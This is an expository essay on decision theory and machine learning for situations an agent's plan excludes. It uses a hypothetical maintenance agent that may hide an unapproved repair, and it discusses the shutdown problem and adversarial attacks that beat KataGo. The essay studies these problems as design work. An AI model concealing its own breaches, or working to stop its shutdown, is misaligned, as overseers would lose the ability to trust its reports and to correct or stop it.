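The three views agree more about what a designer should do than about what an agent looking at a full box should do. If the predictor reads the program after the designer has written it, writing it is an ordinary act that affects what the predictor will do. Yudkowsky and Soares note that causal and evidential agents would bind themselves to taking only B if they had advance notice. Schwarz agrees that an engineer should take such effects into account, but warns that the best design depends on the environment.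 For example, if somebody punished agents for following functional decision theory, an engineer would be wise not to build an agent that follows it.

Schwarz would rather change what the agent cares about. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse a blackmailer without any special theory of choice. If the maintenance agent placed a value of more than 0.4 on honesty for its own sake, it would report at q = 0.1 even when choosing afresh. Schwarz acknowledges that his preferred agent would still take both boxes, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

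### Inputs that cannot arise

If the driver is never wrong, an agent that never pays never reaches town. Supposing that this agent is in town then seems contradictory, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that the agent pays. So it is unclear what the driver is predicting. Chris Leong discusses this objection in *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* (2018).

One solution is to let the driver make rare mistakes. She might draw a number from 1 to 10,000 and give everyone a lift if it is 1. An agent that never pays could then reach town, so it makes sense to ask what it would do there. But Leong points out that agents may have reason to treat a perfect predictor differently from a nearly perfect one, so this changes the problem.

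Leong's own solution is to ask about inputs instead of situations. One part of the program turns a sequence of observations, such as "in the desert, then in town", into a label for a kind of world. Another part turns each label into an action, even if a world of that kind could not contain this agent. A program that never pays returns "don't pay" for the label "in town", and the driver predicts this output. She can run the program on that input while they are both still in the desert, because it returns an output even when the input is false. Leong later noticed that updateless decision theory already used much the same technique.

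The predictor's question also needs to specify an input. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* describes a machine that takes a prediction of its own output, 0 or 1, and outputs the other. An agent with the last strategy in the table behaves like this machine, because what it sees in B reveals the prediction. If the predictor tried to foresee whether it would take one box or two, without specifying what it sees, she would always be wrong. But she can correctly predict that it would take both boxes if it saw B full. She therefore leaves B empty, and the agent takes only that box.

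The output on an impossible input may still differ from what the agent would do if the input were true. A program might recognize that its model of the problem rules out being in town. As Leong notes, it could conclude that the model is wrong. It might also suspect that it is being tested and so act differently.

An agent that sees B full may also be the copy that the predictor is running. If so, its choice determines whether she fills the real box. Suppose it cares about what the real agent receives. By taking only B, it gives up $1,000 if it is the real agent but earns the real agent about $1,000,000 if it is the copy. An agent that chooses afresh should therefore take only B if it thinks it has more than about a one in a thousand chance of being the copy.

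Functional decision theory also asks an agent to suppose something mathematically impossible, that its decision function returns a different output from the one it does return. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions, and Schwarz objects that ordinary mathematical reasoning would let us derive anything from them. A predictor doesn't need these suppositions because she only has to run the program, and a designer doesn't need them because two programs with different outputs are different programs.

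### When simulation has a cost

The predictors so far have read the agent for free and followed a fixed rule. Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues (2025), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, study a player who has to pay to simulate another and then does what is best for her. In their main example, Bob sends a robot to ask Alice for a loan. These are the payoffs to Alice and Bob, in thousands of dollars:

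| Alice's choice | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trust fully | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Trust partially (second version only) | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| Walk out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Alice walks out because Bob would do best to send a robot that defects. As with the boxes, Alice never trusts the robot because of what it would do if she did.

Earlier work showed that Alice and Bob can both gain if Alice can pay a small amount, say 2, to learn exactly what Bob's robot will do. She sometimes simulates the robot and sometimes trusts it blindly, and Bob sometimes sends a robot that cooperates and sometimes one that defects. But a robot may use randomness that Alice can't predict, so she can learn only how likely it is to cooperate by simulating it.

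In that case simulation no longer helps. If the robot cooperates with probability c, trusting it fully is worth 20c − 100(1 − c) = 120c − 100 to Alice. Once she has paid for the simulation, she will trust any robot for which this value isn't negative, so Bob has no reason to make c higher than 5/6. At 5/6, trusting is worth 0 to her, so she doesn't recover the 2 she paid. She therefore doesn't simulate, Bob has no reason to send a robot that cooperates, and she walks out as before.

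Kovařík and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation never creates an equilibrium that is better for both players if the simulated player sees the other's move before acting. They assume that the simulated player never chooses a response when another would be better for both. A supervisor who pays to test an agent before installing it could be in Alice's position, since the agent acts only after she has installed it. But Bob gains by making his robot barely trustworthy, and a designer who shares the supervisor's aims would have no reason to do that.

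Simulation does help in the second version of the game, where Alice can also trust partially and the robot cannot tell how far she trusts it. Partial trust is worth 35c − 25 to her, which is more than full trust if c is below 75/85, or about 88%. Bob prefers full trust, so he has a reason to keep c at that threshold. Full trust is then worth about 5.9 to Alice, enough to cover the cost of simulating. In equilibrium, Bob mostly sends this robot but sometimes sends one that always defects, while Alice sometimes simulates and otherwise trusts partially. If simulating costs 2, then 8% of his robots defect, which makes her indifferent between bearing that cost and risking a loss of 25. A lower cost would reduce the share of defecting robots in proportion.

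Both can even do better if Alice learns only the probabilities of Bob's actions and not which one he will take. Suppose Bob has to protect his profits with a password. If Alice could predict the password, she could steal his profits, so he wouldn't deal with her. He can safely deal with her if simulation tells her only that he picks the password at random.

Kovařík and colleagues also found cases where simulation helps players who must coordinate as well as trust each other. They prove that deciding whether it helps in an arbitrary game is NP-hard, so no known method can do this efficiently for all large games.

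## Ways to write a specification for excluded histories

To test a program before installing it, a supervisor needs a specification, a statement of which actions are acceptable at which histories. The designer of the maintenance agent wants Ask at the start and Report after Proceed, and he could list both. Real tasks have far too many histories to list, so designers need a shorter description from which the acceptable actions follow.

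The table compares five methods at an audit probability of q = 0.1, where reporting an unapproved repair is worth 1 to the agent and concealing it is worth 1.4.

| Method | What the designer supplies | Result after Proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for breaches | The action to take after each kind of breach | Report |
| Small random errors | Payoffs, beliefs and a minimum probability for every action | Conceal |
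| Structural preferences | Payoffs, and beliefs after every possible surprise | No ranking of Report and Conceal |
| Knowledge-based programs | Instructions that depend on what the agent believes | "Do what is best" allows both |
| Dynamic Strong Maximality | A ranking of outcomes that may have gaps | Unsettled |

### Rules for what to do after a breach

The most direct method is to write a second rule for an agent that has broken the first: "Ask before any repair. If you have made a repair without approval, report it." Philosophers call the second rule a contrary-to-duty obligation. Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that the standard logic of obligation handles such rules badly. In his example, a man ought to go and help his neighbours, but he doesn't go. He ought to tell them he is coming if he goes, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them.

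The same puzzle arises at the waterworks:

1. The agent ought to ask for approval.
2. It ought to be the case that, if the agent asks, it files no breach report.
3. If the agent does not ask, it ought to file a breach report.
4. The agent does not ask.

In the standard logic, whatever follows from what ought to be the case also ought to be the case. Sentences 1 and 2 therefore imply that the agent ought not to file a breach report, while 3 and 4 imply that it ought to file one. The logic does not allow both obligations, although the four sentences seem compatible.

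To avoid the contradiction, we could give sentence 3 the same form as sentence 2: "it ought to be the case that, if the agent does not ask, it files a breach report", but this follows from sentence 1 alone. If everything is as it should be, the agent asks, so any statement about what happens if it doesn't ask is trivially true. Sentence 1 therefore also implies that it ought to be the case that, if the agent does not ask, it floods the building.

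A better solution, which Bengt Hansson developed in 1969, is to make the obligation conditional. The designer ranks asking best, proceeding and reporting second, and proceeding and concealing worst. Under a given condition, the agent ought to do whatever it does in the best outcomes that satisfy that condition. It therefore ought to report the breach if it proceeds, even though the best outcome overall has no breach report. A specification that attaches each acceptable action to a history works in much the same way, because it never requires the agent both to report and not to report at the same history.

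Chisholm's own example is harder, because the man would have to tell his neighbours before he set out. A designer might similarly want the agent to warn the night technician before any unapproved repair. When the warning is due, the agent has not yet broken a rule, so its history is not an excluded one. The designer does not want the agent to make an unapproved repair at all, but considers it worse to make one without warning. The designer can express this preference with a ranking, but not with a list of acceptable actions.

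Direct rules give the designer Report at any value of q, but only for the breaches he thought of. The rules also create new possible breaches. An agent that conceals a repair has broken the reporting rule, so the designer needs a third rule for what it does when asked about something it concealed. Ranking outcomes avoids writing these rules one by one, but the ranking must also cover uncertain outcomes. If the agent doesn't know whether its notes are genuine, the designer has to decide how a false report compares with a missing one.

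Writing the rule down does not make an agent follow it. An agent that chooses by its payoffs would still conceal at q = 0.1. The designer would have to build the rule into the program, try to teach it by training the agent on examples of recovery, or change the payoffs.

### Small random errors

The designer can assume that the agent makes mistakes instead of supplying a rule about reporting. In effect, this is Selten's idea of a trembling hand. The agent takes every available action with at least a small probability e, whatever it intends. The designer finds the best strategy under this constraint and then lets e shrink towards zero.

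Let p be the probability that the agent proceeds and r the probability that it reports if it has proceeded. At q = 0.1, its expected payoff is

3(1 − p) + p[r + 1.4(1 − r)] = 3 − 1.6p − 0.4pr.

Without errors, the agent sets p to 0 and r has no effect. With errors, p cannot fall below e, so r matters. The payoff is highest when both p and r are as low as possible, so the agent asks with probability 1 − e and, if it has proceeded, conceals with probability 1 − e.

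At e = 0.01, an agent that intends to conceal expects about 2.984 and one that intends to report expects about 2.980. The difference approaches zero as e does, but concealing is better for every e between zero and one half, so the limit is "Ask; if you have proceeded, Conceal".

So small errors do break the tie between the two asking strategies, but in the direction that the payoffs favour. A designer who wants the agent to report has to change what it expects to follow:

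- He can raise the probability of an audit above 1/6.
- He can make concealment under audit worth less than −8 instead of −4. Without errors, a heavier penalty did nothing to separate the two asking strategies.
- He can add a bonus of more than 0.4 for reporting. It has to stay below 2, or the agent will gain by making unapproved repairs in order to report them.

If the designer doesn't know q, a bonus between 1 and 2 works for every value of q. It makes reporting worth more than 2, the most that concealing can be worth, but less than the 3 that asking is worth.

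Errors break the tie between the two asking strategies only if they affect individual actions. If an error instead replaces the agent's entire strategy, before it starts, with one of the four strategies at random, an agent that intended to ask follows its own strategy only when no error has occurred. In that case it asks and never reaches the position after Proceed, so the action it intended there has no effect and the two asking strategies tie again.

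The designer must also decide how likely other people's errors are. If somebody opens the repair log, the agent's choice again depends on how likely the auditor is to err relative to the technician, which the method does not specify.

Finally, the incentive is proportional to how often the errors occur. If the agent proceeds by mistake once in a million tasks, choosing well afterwards is worth 0.4 millionths per task. An agent that calculates exactly would still find the better action, but one that approximates could easily miss it.

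### Ranking plans by what follows a surprise

*Foundations for Structural Preferences* (Siniscalchi, 2026) breaks ties between plans without initially assigning surprises a positive probability. The agent can consider an event virtually impossible and still strictly prefer, from the beginning, a plan that would handle it well.

He illustrates this with a carmaker in the early 2000s that is virtually certain that neither battery cars nor fuel-cell cars will work. The firm can research one technology first or do nothing, and a subsidy may cover the cost. If the research costs the firm anything, it prefers to do nothing, however profitable a working battery would be. If the subsidy covers the full cost, the firm strictly prefers to research batteries, whereas a standard expected-utility maximizer with the same beliefs would be indifferent because it multiplies the profit by a probability of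 zero.

The definition uses a conditional probability system, which consists of the agent's beliefs after each event it might observe. A perturbation is a sequence of ordinary probability distributions that each give every such event a positive probability and whose conditional probabilities approach the agent's beliefs. The agent strictly prefers one plan to another if, for *every* perturbation, the first plan has the higher expected utility from some point in the sequence onwards. Siniscalchi considers only beliefs that have at least one perturbation, which excludes the cycle among the pump's three faults.

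Requiring agreement among all perturbations leaves some plans unranked. Suppose that if the carmaker learned that either batteries or fuel cells work, it would be certain that the other doesn't. If both would be equally profitable, it cannot rank researching only batteries against researching only fuel cells, because its beliefs don't determine which is more likely to work. Suppose instead that it would give fuel cells a 50% chance if batteries worked, but would be certain of batteries if fuel cells worked. Batteries are then twice as likely to work as fuel cells, so it prefers to research batteries.

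At the waterworks, structural preferences help with surprises about other people. The agent may be certain that its supervisor will answer a request. If she doesn't, it can wait or phone the duty engineer. If the agent would think phoning better at that point, then from the start it strictly prefers the plan that includes phoning.

They do not help after Proceed. Siniscalchi assumes that the agent compares strategies by reducing them to acts, which assign an outcome to each state of the world. Here the states are "audit" and "no audit", and both asking strategies give the agent 3 in each. They are therefore the same act, so neither can be strictly better than the other. Siniscalchi leaves dropping this assumption to future work.

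A designer could get around the problem by treating the agent's slips as events in the world. A slip turns an intended Ask into Proceed, and the two strategies then become different acts:

| State of the world | Ask; if you have proceeded, Report | Ask; if you have proceeded, Conceal |
|---|---|---|
| No slip | 3 | 3 |
| Slip, no audit | 1 | 2 |
| Slip, audit | 1 | −4 |

The agent strictly prefers the strategy that conceals if it would put the probability of an audit after a slip at 10%, and prefers the strategy that reports if it would put that probability at 30%. The designer can therefore obtain Report by giving the agent a conditional belief above 1/6. But if the true rate is 10%, this builds a false belief into the agent, and the agent may rely on that belief in other decisions.

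An experimenter can elicit structural preferences without bringing the surprise about. Before the work begins, the agent chooses its first action and one of two bets. When the work is over, a fair lottery determines whether the agent receives the result of the work or of the bet. One bet might pay 1 if there is a slip followed by an audit, and the other might pay x if there is a slip. Both are worthless to an ordinary expected-utility maximizer that is sure it won't slip. An agent with structural preferences chooses the first bet if the probability it assigns to an audit given a slip is above x, and the second if it is below. The experimenter can estimate this probability by varying x to find where the agent switches bets.

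This works only if the agent cares about the payments and its preferences satisfy the axioms. If the agent cannot rank two bets, its answer to a forced choice is meaningless. Siniscalchi suggests adapting newer methods that allow people not to choose. Even with a perfect measurement of the agent's beliefs and preferences, the designer would still need to check that the program acts on them after a slip.

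### Programs that test the agent's beliefs

A designer can also write instructions that refer to what the agent believes. Halpern and Moses's *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Games Using Knowledge-Based Programs* gives the example of a program that sends Ann a message if the agent doesn't know that she has received some information. The programmer doesn't have to anticipate how the agent might learn this, whether from a receipt, a reply or a third person.

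Halpern and Moses express rational choice as a program of this kind. The agent makes a move if it believes that it is about to make that move and that no other move would give it a higher expected payoff. The second belief is counterfactual, because an agent that is about to ask has to consider what would happen if it proceeded instead. Halpern and Moses evaluate this by changing the agent's move at that one point and keeping everything else the same, including the rest of its strategy. The maintenance agent therefore compares the 3 from Ask with either 1 or 1.4, depending on its entry for the position after Proceed.

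A computer cannot execute such a program directly, because whether the agent's beliefs pass the tests depends on how everyone behaves, including the agent, and that behavior depends on the program. Halpern and Moses instead ask which ordinary strategies *implement* the program. They work out the agent's beliefs assuming it follows a given strategy, then check that the strategy takes the same actions as the program in every course of events with positive probability. A program may have no implementation, one or several.

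Both asking strategies implement the program for rational choice. Each takes the best action at the start, and the position after Proceed has probability zero, so the check is never applied to it.

The problem also affects instructions that have nothing to do with payoffs. As Halpern and Moses define belief, an agent believes nothing at a state of probability zero. The instruction "if you believe you have made an unapproved repair, report it" therefore never takes effect after Proceed, while the instruction "unless you believe that your supervisor knows about every repair, report" always takes effect. A programmer could easily write one of these forms when the other was needed.

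Giving every history a positive probability lets the agent form beliefs at every history in the usual way. The probability may be infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Halpern and Moses use this idea to characterize sequential equilibrium. For the maintenance agent at q = 0.1, sequential equilibrium means concealing after Proceed. If even infinitesimal differences in expected payoff count, they obtain Selten's trembling-hand equilibrium instead.

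A designer who uses this method should require the strategy and the program to agree at every history. Halpern and Moses's definition, read literally, still requires agreement only in courses of events whose probability is more than infinitesimal, which would leave the entry after Proceed unchecked.

The designer also has to decide what the agent's internal state records. Halpern and Moses discuss a game by Piccione and Rubinstein in which a coin toss sends the agent left or right. The agent sees the result and can stop for a payoff of 2 or continue. If it continues, it forgets the result and then has to guess it. However, an agent that remembers its strategy may not need to guess. If its strategy was to continue only after "right", it can infer the result from having continued.

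Similarly, suppose the maintenance agent remembers that its strategy was to ask, but finds a note saying that it proceeded. It can conclude that it did not reach this history by following its strategy. If it is instructed to report any repair it believes it made without approval, it could then respond differently to its own slip than to a forged note, provided it has well-defined beliefs at this history and some evidence to tell the two apart.

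### Preferences with gaps

The methods based on payoffs assume that the agent can compare Report with Conceal. But an agent may have incomplete preferences, so that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. The mule may still have no preference if the bale is made slightly larger, whereas an indifferent mule would then prefer the hay.

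Elliott Thornley has proposed building such gaps into AI agents so that they have no reason to resist being shut down. A common worry is that these agents can lose out through a series of individually acceptable choices. Suppose an agent has A and can swap it for B, then swap B for A−, which is slightly worse than A. The agent cannot compare B with A or A−. Both swaps seem acceptable, but the agent ends up with A− when it could have kept A.

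Sami Petersen's rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Dynamic Strong Maximality, is meant to prevent this. It builds on Strong Maximality, from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under Strong Maximality, the agent first discards every option it likes less than some other available option. It then discards any option it considers exactly as good as a discarded one, and repeats this step until there are no more to discard.

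Petersen adds a condition about the past, so that a plan is permissible at a point of decision if it is strongly maximal there and the agent did not earlier prefer another such plan to it. Once the agent has swapped A for B, the rule forbids swapping B for A−, because at the start the agent preferred keeping A.

It is unclear what the rule permits after Proceed. Only Report and Conceal remain, and at the start the agent preferred Ask to both. The phrase "no other such plan" has two possible readings:

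- Perhaps an earlier preference counts only if the better plan is still available. Ask is then irrelevant, and at q = 0.1 the agent conceals. But on this reading the added condition does nothing for an agent whose preferences stay the same. Any available plan that it used to prefer, it still prefers, so Strong Maximality alone would discard the worse one. In the swapping example, A is no longer available at the second swap, so the agent could accept A− after all.
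- Perhaps better plans count even after the agent has passed them up. Petersen's proof that the agent never ends up with something worse than it could have had needs this reading. But then neither Report nor Conceal is permissible, and the agent has nothing left to choose.

An agent that follows the rule never reaches such a history, so the proof is unaffected. Petersen encounters a similar problem with agents that discover new options as they go. Such an agent may learn that none of its remaining options is permissible given the full set, and he notes that it "still has to pick one". His extended rule ignores what the agent later learns about branches it can no longer reach, because counting that information would sometimes leave the rule undefined. This extension doesn't help the maintenance agent, which knew about Ask all along. Petersen does not settle what an agent should do after breaking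 the rule.

A designer could add that after any departure from its plan, the agent should treat its current history as a new beginning. With the original payoffs, it would then conceal at q = 0.1. If it had a gap between Report and Conceal, for instance because it couldn't weigh honesty against finishing its work, both would be permissible. (A resolute agent, which keeps to its original plan, needs a similar addition, because the plan "Ask" contains no instruction for this history.)

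### Agents that accept shutdown

Thornley wants gaps in an agent's preferences because of a theorem about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. Thorstad (2026) sets out the theorem and its six assumptions in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. It will reliably choose to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and it will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward.

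For example, suppose that staying on is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 4. The probability that the shutdown button is pressed is 0.5 if the agent leaves it alone, 0.1 if the agent interferes to prevent a press, and 0.9 if the agent tries to cause one. The expected values of these choices are 7, 9.4 and 4.6, so the agent interferes to prevent a press.

One of the six assumptions is backward induction, so the agent's specification must cover excluded histories. An agent that leaves the button alone must first predict what it would do after disabling it. Thorstad notes that some authors reject backward induction, but he does not challenge it himself. He also accepts the assumptions that preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available, and two conditions on choices between lotteries.

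Thorstad challenges the sixth assumption, that the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in whether it tried to manipulate the button. He adds an earlier step in which a human can ask the agent to shut down. The request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so the agent may prefer to shut down even if it cares only about consequences. An agent that cares about respecting human wishes will also not be indifferent between complying with a request and defying it. Thorstad compares this with his dog, which wants to eat something it has found on a walk but drops it when he asks.

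Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an aversion to manipulating the button. Thorstad replies that designers need to train this aversion only if the agent would otherwise cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop, and that the theorem doesn't show that it would. The reply seems fair as a criticism of using the theorem in arguments about catastrophe. It helps a designer less with the maintenance agent, which might conceal a repair when nobody has asked it anything.

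Thornley's solution keeps the indifference to button manipulation and gives up complete preferences. The agent has preferences only between histories of the same length, so it has no reason to make a longer or shorter one more likely. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that an agent following Petersen's rule might choose one plan at the start and then behave as if its preferences were complete. If that plan involved keeping the button unpressed, the agent might stop its operators from pressing it. Petersen replied that the important point was that several plans were permissible at the outset. He agreed that this alone would not make an agent accept shutdown, and said the rest of Thornley's proposal had to do that.

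Carissa Cullen and colleagues tried a version of the idea in simple grid worlds, where agents collect coins and can press buttons that change the episode's length. According to Thorstad, they trained agents to do well on two measures, neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is highest when every possible episode length is equally likely. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, and about 0.47 if it chooses one 90% of the time. Usefulness compares the coins the agent collects with the most it could have collected in an episode of the same length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

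Thorstad objects that this can greatly reduce what an agent achieves. In one of his examples, an episode lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button to collect more coins, but a neutral agent presses it only half the time. The extra steps could give access to any number of coins, so the loss has no upper limit. The neutral agent still gets a perfect usefulness score, because the measure compares it only with other agents whose episodes are equally long. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

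Neutrality could also make an agent quite often follow a history that the designer wants to avoid. Suppose the supervisor shuts down any agent that reports an unapproved repair, and the agent keeps running if it asks or conceals. The only short history is then "Proceed, then Report", and the best long one begins with Ask. An agent with perfect scores on both measures would ask half the time and make an unapproved repair and report it the other half. Thornley's full proposal also restricts how agents choose between lotteries, and a designer would need to check whether those restrictions prevent this.

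## Why training constrains learned policies weakly at excluded histories

A designer who has written a specification still has to produce an agent that follows it. If the agent is a learned policy, its choice after Proceed depends on what its training contained about that position. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) distinguishes between planning, which computes a solution from a known model, and learning, which approximates one from sampled interaction. Folding back is a form of planning and covers every history, but an agent that learns from its own behavior gets little data about the histories it avoids.

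### How often the policy visits a history

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy's parameters to raise its expected payoff, J. Policy-gradient methods estimate how J changes with each parameter, then adjust the parameters slightly in the direction that increases J.

J is the sum of probability times payoff over all complete courses of events. The parameters affect only the probabilities. The probability of a course of events is a product with one factor for each of the agent's actions and one for each event outside its control, so differentiating it gives one term for each action. A course of events passes through any given history at most once, so we can collect the terms that belong to the same history h:

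gradient of J = sum over h of d(h) × [sum over a of Q(h, a) × gradient of π(a|h)]

Here π(a|h) is the probability that the policy takes action a at h. Q(h, a) is the expected payoff if the agent takes a at h and follows the policy afterwards, and d(h) is the probability that the agent reaches h. The part in brackets measures how much the agent would gain at h from a small change in its choice there. This part is multiplied by d(h), which is zero at an excluded history, so such a history contributes nothing.

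For the maintenance agent at q = 0.5, reporting an unapproved repair is worth 1 and concealing it is worth −1. Suppose a separate parameter x controls only the choice after Proceed, and Report has probability r = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The derivative of r is r(1 − r), which is 0.25 at r = 0.5. Report is worth 2 more than Conceal, so the gradient for x at this point is P(Proceed) × 0.25 × 2.

| Probability of Proceed | Gradient for x | Expected visits in 10,000 training episodes |
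|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the agent learns to ask, it moves down the table and almost stops learning what to do if it hasn't asked. Suppose both choices start at 50% and training follows the exact gradient in small steps, with the same learning rate for both. By the time the probability of Proceed has fallen to one in a thousand, the probability of Report has risen only to about 78%. It reaches about 89% when Proceed has fallen to one in a million, but that takes roughly a thousand times as many steps.

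In practice, training estimates the gradient from samples, which weakens the constraint further. If the agent makes an unapproved repair once in a thousand episodes, about 90% of batches of 100 episodes will contain none. Some methods rescale each parameter's gradient, which can compensate for a small gradient but not for a batch with no unapproved repairs.

By its own standard, the method is working properly, since the two asking strategies earn the same.

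### What determines the choice instead

If training hardly changes the choice after Proceed, that choice depends on what the policy was like before training. With a separate parameter, it depends on the starting value of x. If earlier training had already reduced the probability of Proceed to one in a thousand, with Report still at 50%, then halving the rate of unapproved repairs again would raise Report only to about 53%.

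In large neural networks, the same parameters usually affect the output at many histories, so learning to ask also changes what the agent would do after Proceed, even if it never reaches that point. Training might strengthen a general tendency to tell the supervisor things, which would make both asking and reporting more likely. But the agent might instead learn that good transcripts never mention unapproved work, which would make it more likely to conceal such work.

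The effect can be large. Suppose training raises the probability of Ask from 50% to 99.9%, which increases its log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) by about 6.9. The probability of Report, also initially 50%, rises to 97% if half of this increase carries over to it, but falls to 3% if half carries over with the opposite sign. The two resulting agents choose Ask equally often, and the payoffs after Proceed did not contribute to the difference in their probabilities of Report.

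### Imitation has the same gap

A designer can also train an agent to copy demonstrators, which raises the probability the policy gives to each action they took. If the demonstrators always ask, their records contain no choice between Report and Conceal, so the gradient for x is exactly zero. An imitator that would report 1% of the time fits the demonstrations as well as one that would report 99%.

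Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed how such gaps affect long tasks in 2010. Suppose a task has T steps, and at histories the demonstrators visit, the imitator departs from their behavior with probability at most ε per step. After its first departure it may have no examples to follow, so in the worst case it gets every later step wrong too. A first departure at step t then makes T − t + 1 steps wrong. Summing over all possible first departures gives an average of at most εT(T + 1)/2 wrong steps, which grows with the square of the task's length. With ε = 0.001, this limit is 0.055 wrong steps for a 10-step task and about 5 for a 100-step task. An imitator that recovered immediately after each departure would average at most εT wrong steps, or 0.1 in the longer task.

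In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The learner acts, an expert says what she would have done at each history the learner reached, and the designer adds her answers to the training data and trains the learner again. This gives the learner examples of how to recover from its own mistakes.

In 2024, Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra qualified the quadratic growth. They showed that ordinary imitation doesn't need more demonstrations for longer tasks if the total payoff stays within a fixed range and the policies are not too complex to learn. If an imitator reproduces the demonstrators' whole course of action with probability 1 − δ, and no two courses of action differ in payoff by more than R, it loses at most δR on average, however long the task is. But this bound holds even if the imitator behaves as badly as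 possible whenever it departs from the demonstrations, so it gives a designer no reason to expect a report after an unapproved repair.

DAgger does better here, although it still depends on how often the learner reaches the position. If the learner proceeds once in a thousand tasks, the expert can correct its next action only about once in a thousand tasks. However, the data also include corrections from earlier rounds, when the learner may have proceeded more often. The expert can label the position "Report" even when q = 0.1 and the payoffs favor concealing.

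### Losing at Go in unfamiliar positions

Go is a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns by self-play, so its training games mostly contain positions that two copies of it reach when playing each other. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates who will win, and a search looks ahead before each move. Researchers measure the size of this search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines per move.

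In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position, but it couldn't read the network's parameters and had to play by the normal rules. It trained against frozen versions of KataGo, starting with early, weak ones, and learned only from its own moves.

The researchers' first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while that could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. A new attacker trained against this version exploited a different weakness. It got KataGo to form a large group of stones that looped around and connected to itself, and then captured the group.

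This "cyclic" attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the group. Amateurs can beat the attacker, even though training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

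According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack's website, KataGo's creator David Wu suggested that programs like KataGo struggle to judge such looping groups, which are normally very rare. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo's own strategy leads to these positions against some opponents, so strictly speaking they are not excluded histories. They were rare in training because its usual opponent, a copy of itself, didn't steer towards them. But the factor d(h) does not depend on whose choices make a history rare, so these positions got little training, just as excluded histories do.

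Wang and colleagues also mention an experiment by Lan and others that is closer to an excluded history. Adding two carefully chosen moves to a board made KataGo play badly when its search was limited to fewer than 50 visits, although a deeper search showed that the moves hardly changed its chances of winning. Wang and colleagues call this input unrealistic because the record implies that KataGo *chose* a seemingly poor move on its previous turn. That is a fair objection to the input as an attack in a real game, but a designer worried about lapses wants to know how the program plays after such a record.

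### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 games against a new network at just 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues retrained the attacker against the repaired networks, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the attack.

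Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs more thoroughly. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had added more positions and raised their share to a few tenths of a percent of games. For the second, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, over nine rounds, with KataGo playing 18% of its games against the latest attacker. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points more directly.

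| Repair | Wins by attackers from before the repair or from earlier rounds | Wins by a newly trained attacker at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Starting some games from cyclic positions | None for the original attacker | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | A few percent | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (at 512 visits) | 78% |

All three new attackers in the table used cyclic groups. A human would find the variations about equally easy to handle, but the repaired programs did not generalize well from one to another. Tseng and colleagues also found a quite different weakness. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games against the strongest network from the end of 2023 at 512 visits, though it was considerably less effective when KataGo searched more.

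The transformer result makes the convolutional network an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, since playing only an identical opponent may discourage exploration, but they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem. Lack of examples can't be the whole explanation, because the second repair supplied plenty of cyclic positions and new variations of the attack still worked. How far a network generalizes from its examples also matters.

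The newest network they tested dates from May 2024. In July 2026, the top-ranked player Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). He won the last game by playing for territory rather than fighting, so the match is better evidence about KataGo's ordinary strength than about its blind spots. Before the match, he had said that beating AI in an even game was impossible at present (International Business Times, *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*).

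### Learning to predict what actually happens

Agents that reason about each other might learn more from the same experience. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) considers such agents when they play the same game indefinitely and see all past moves. Kang proves that, with probability 1, their play eventually stays close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain much by changing only their own strategy.

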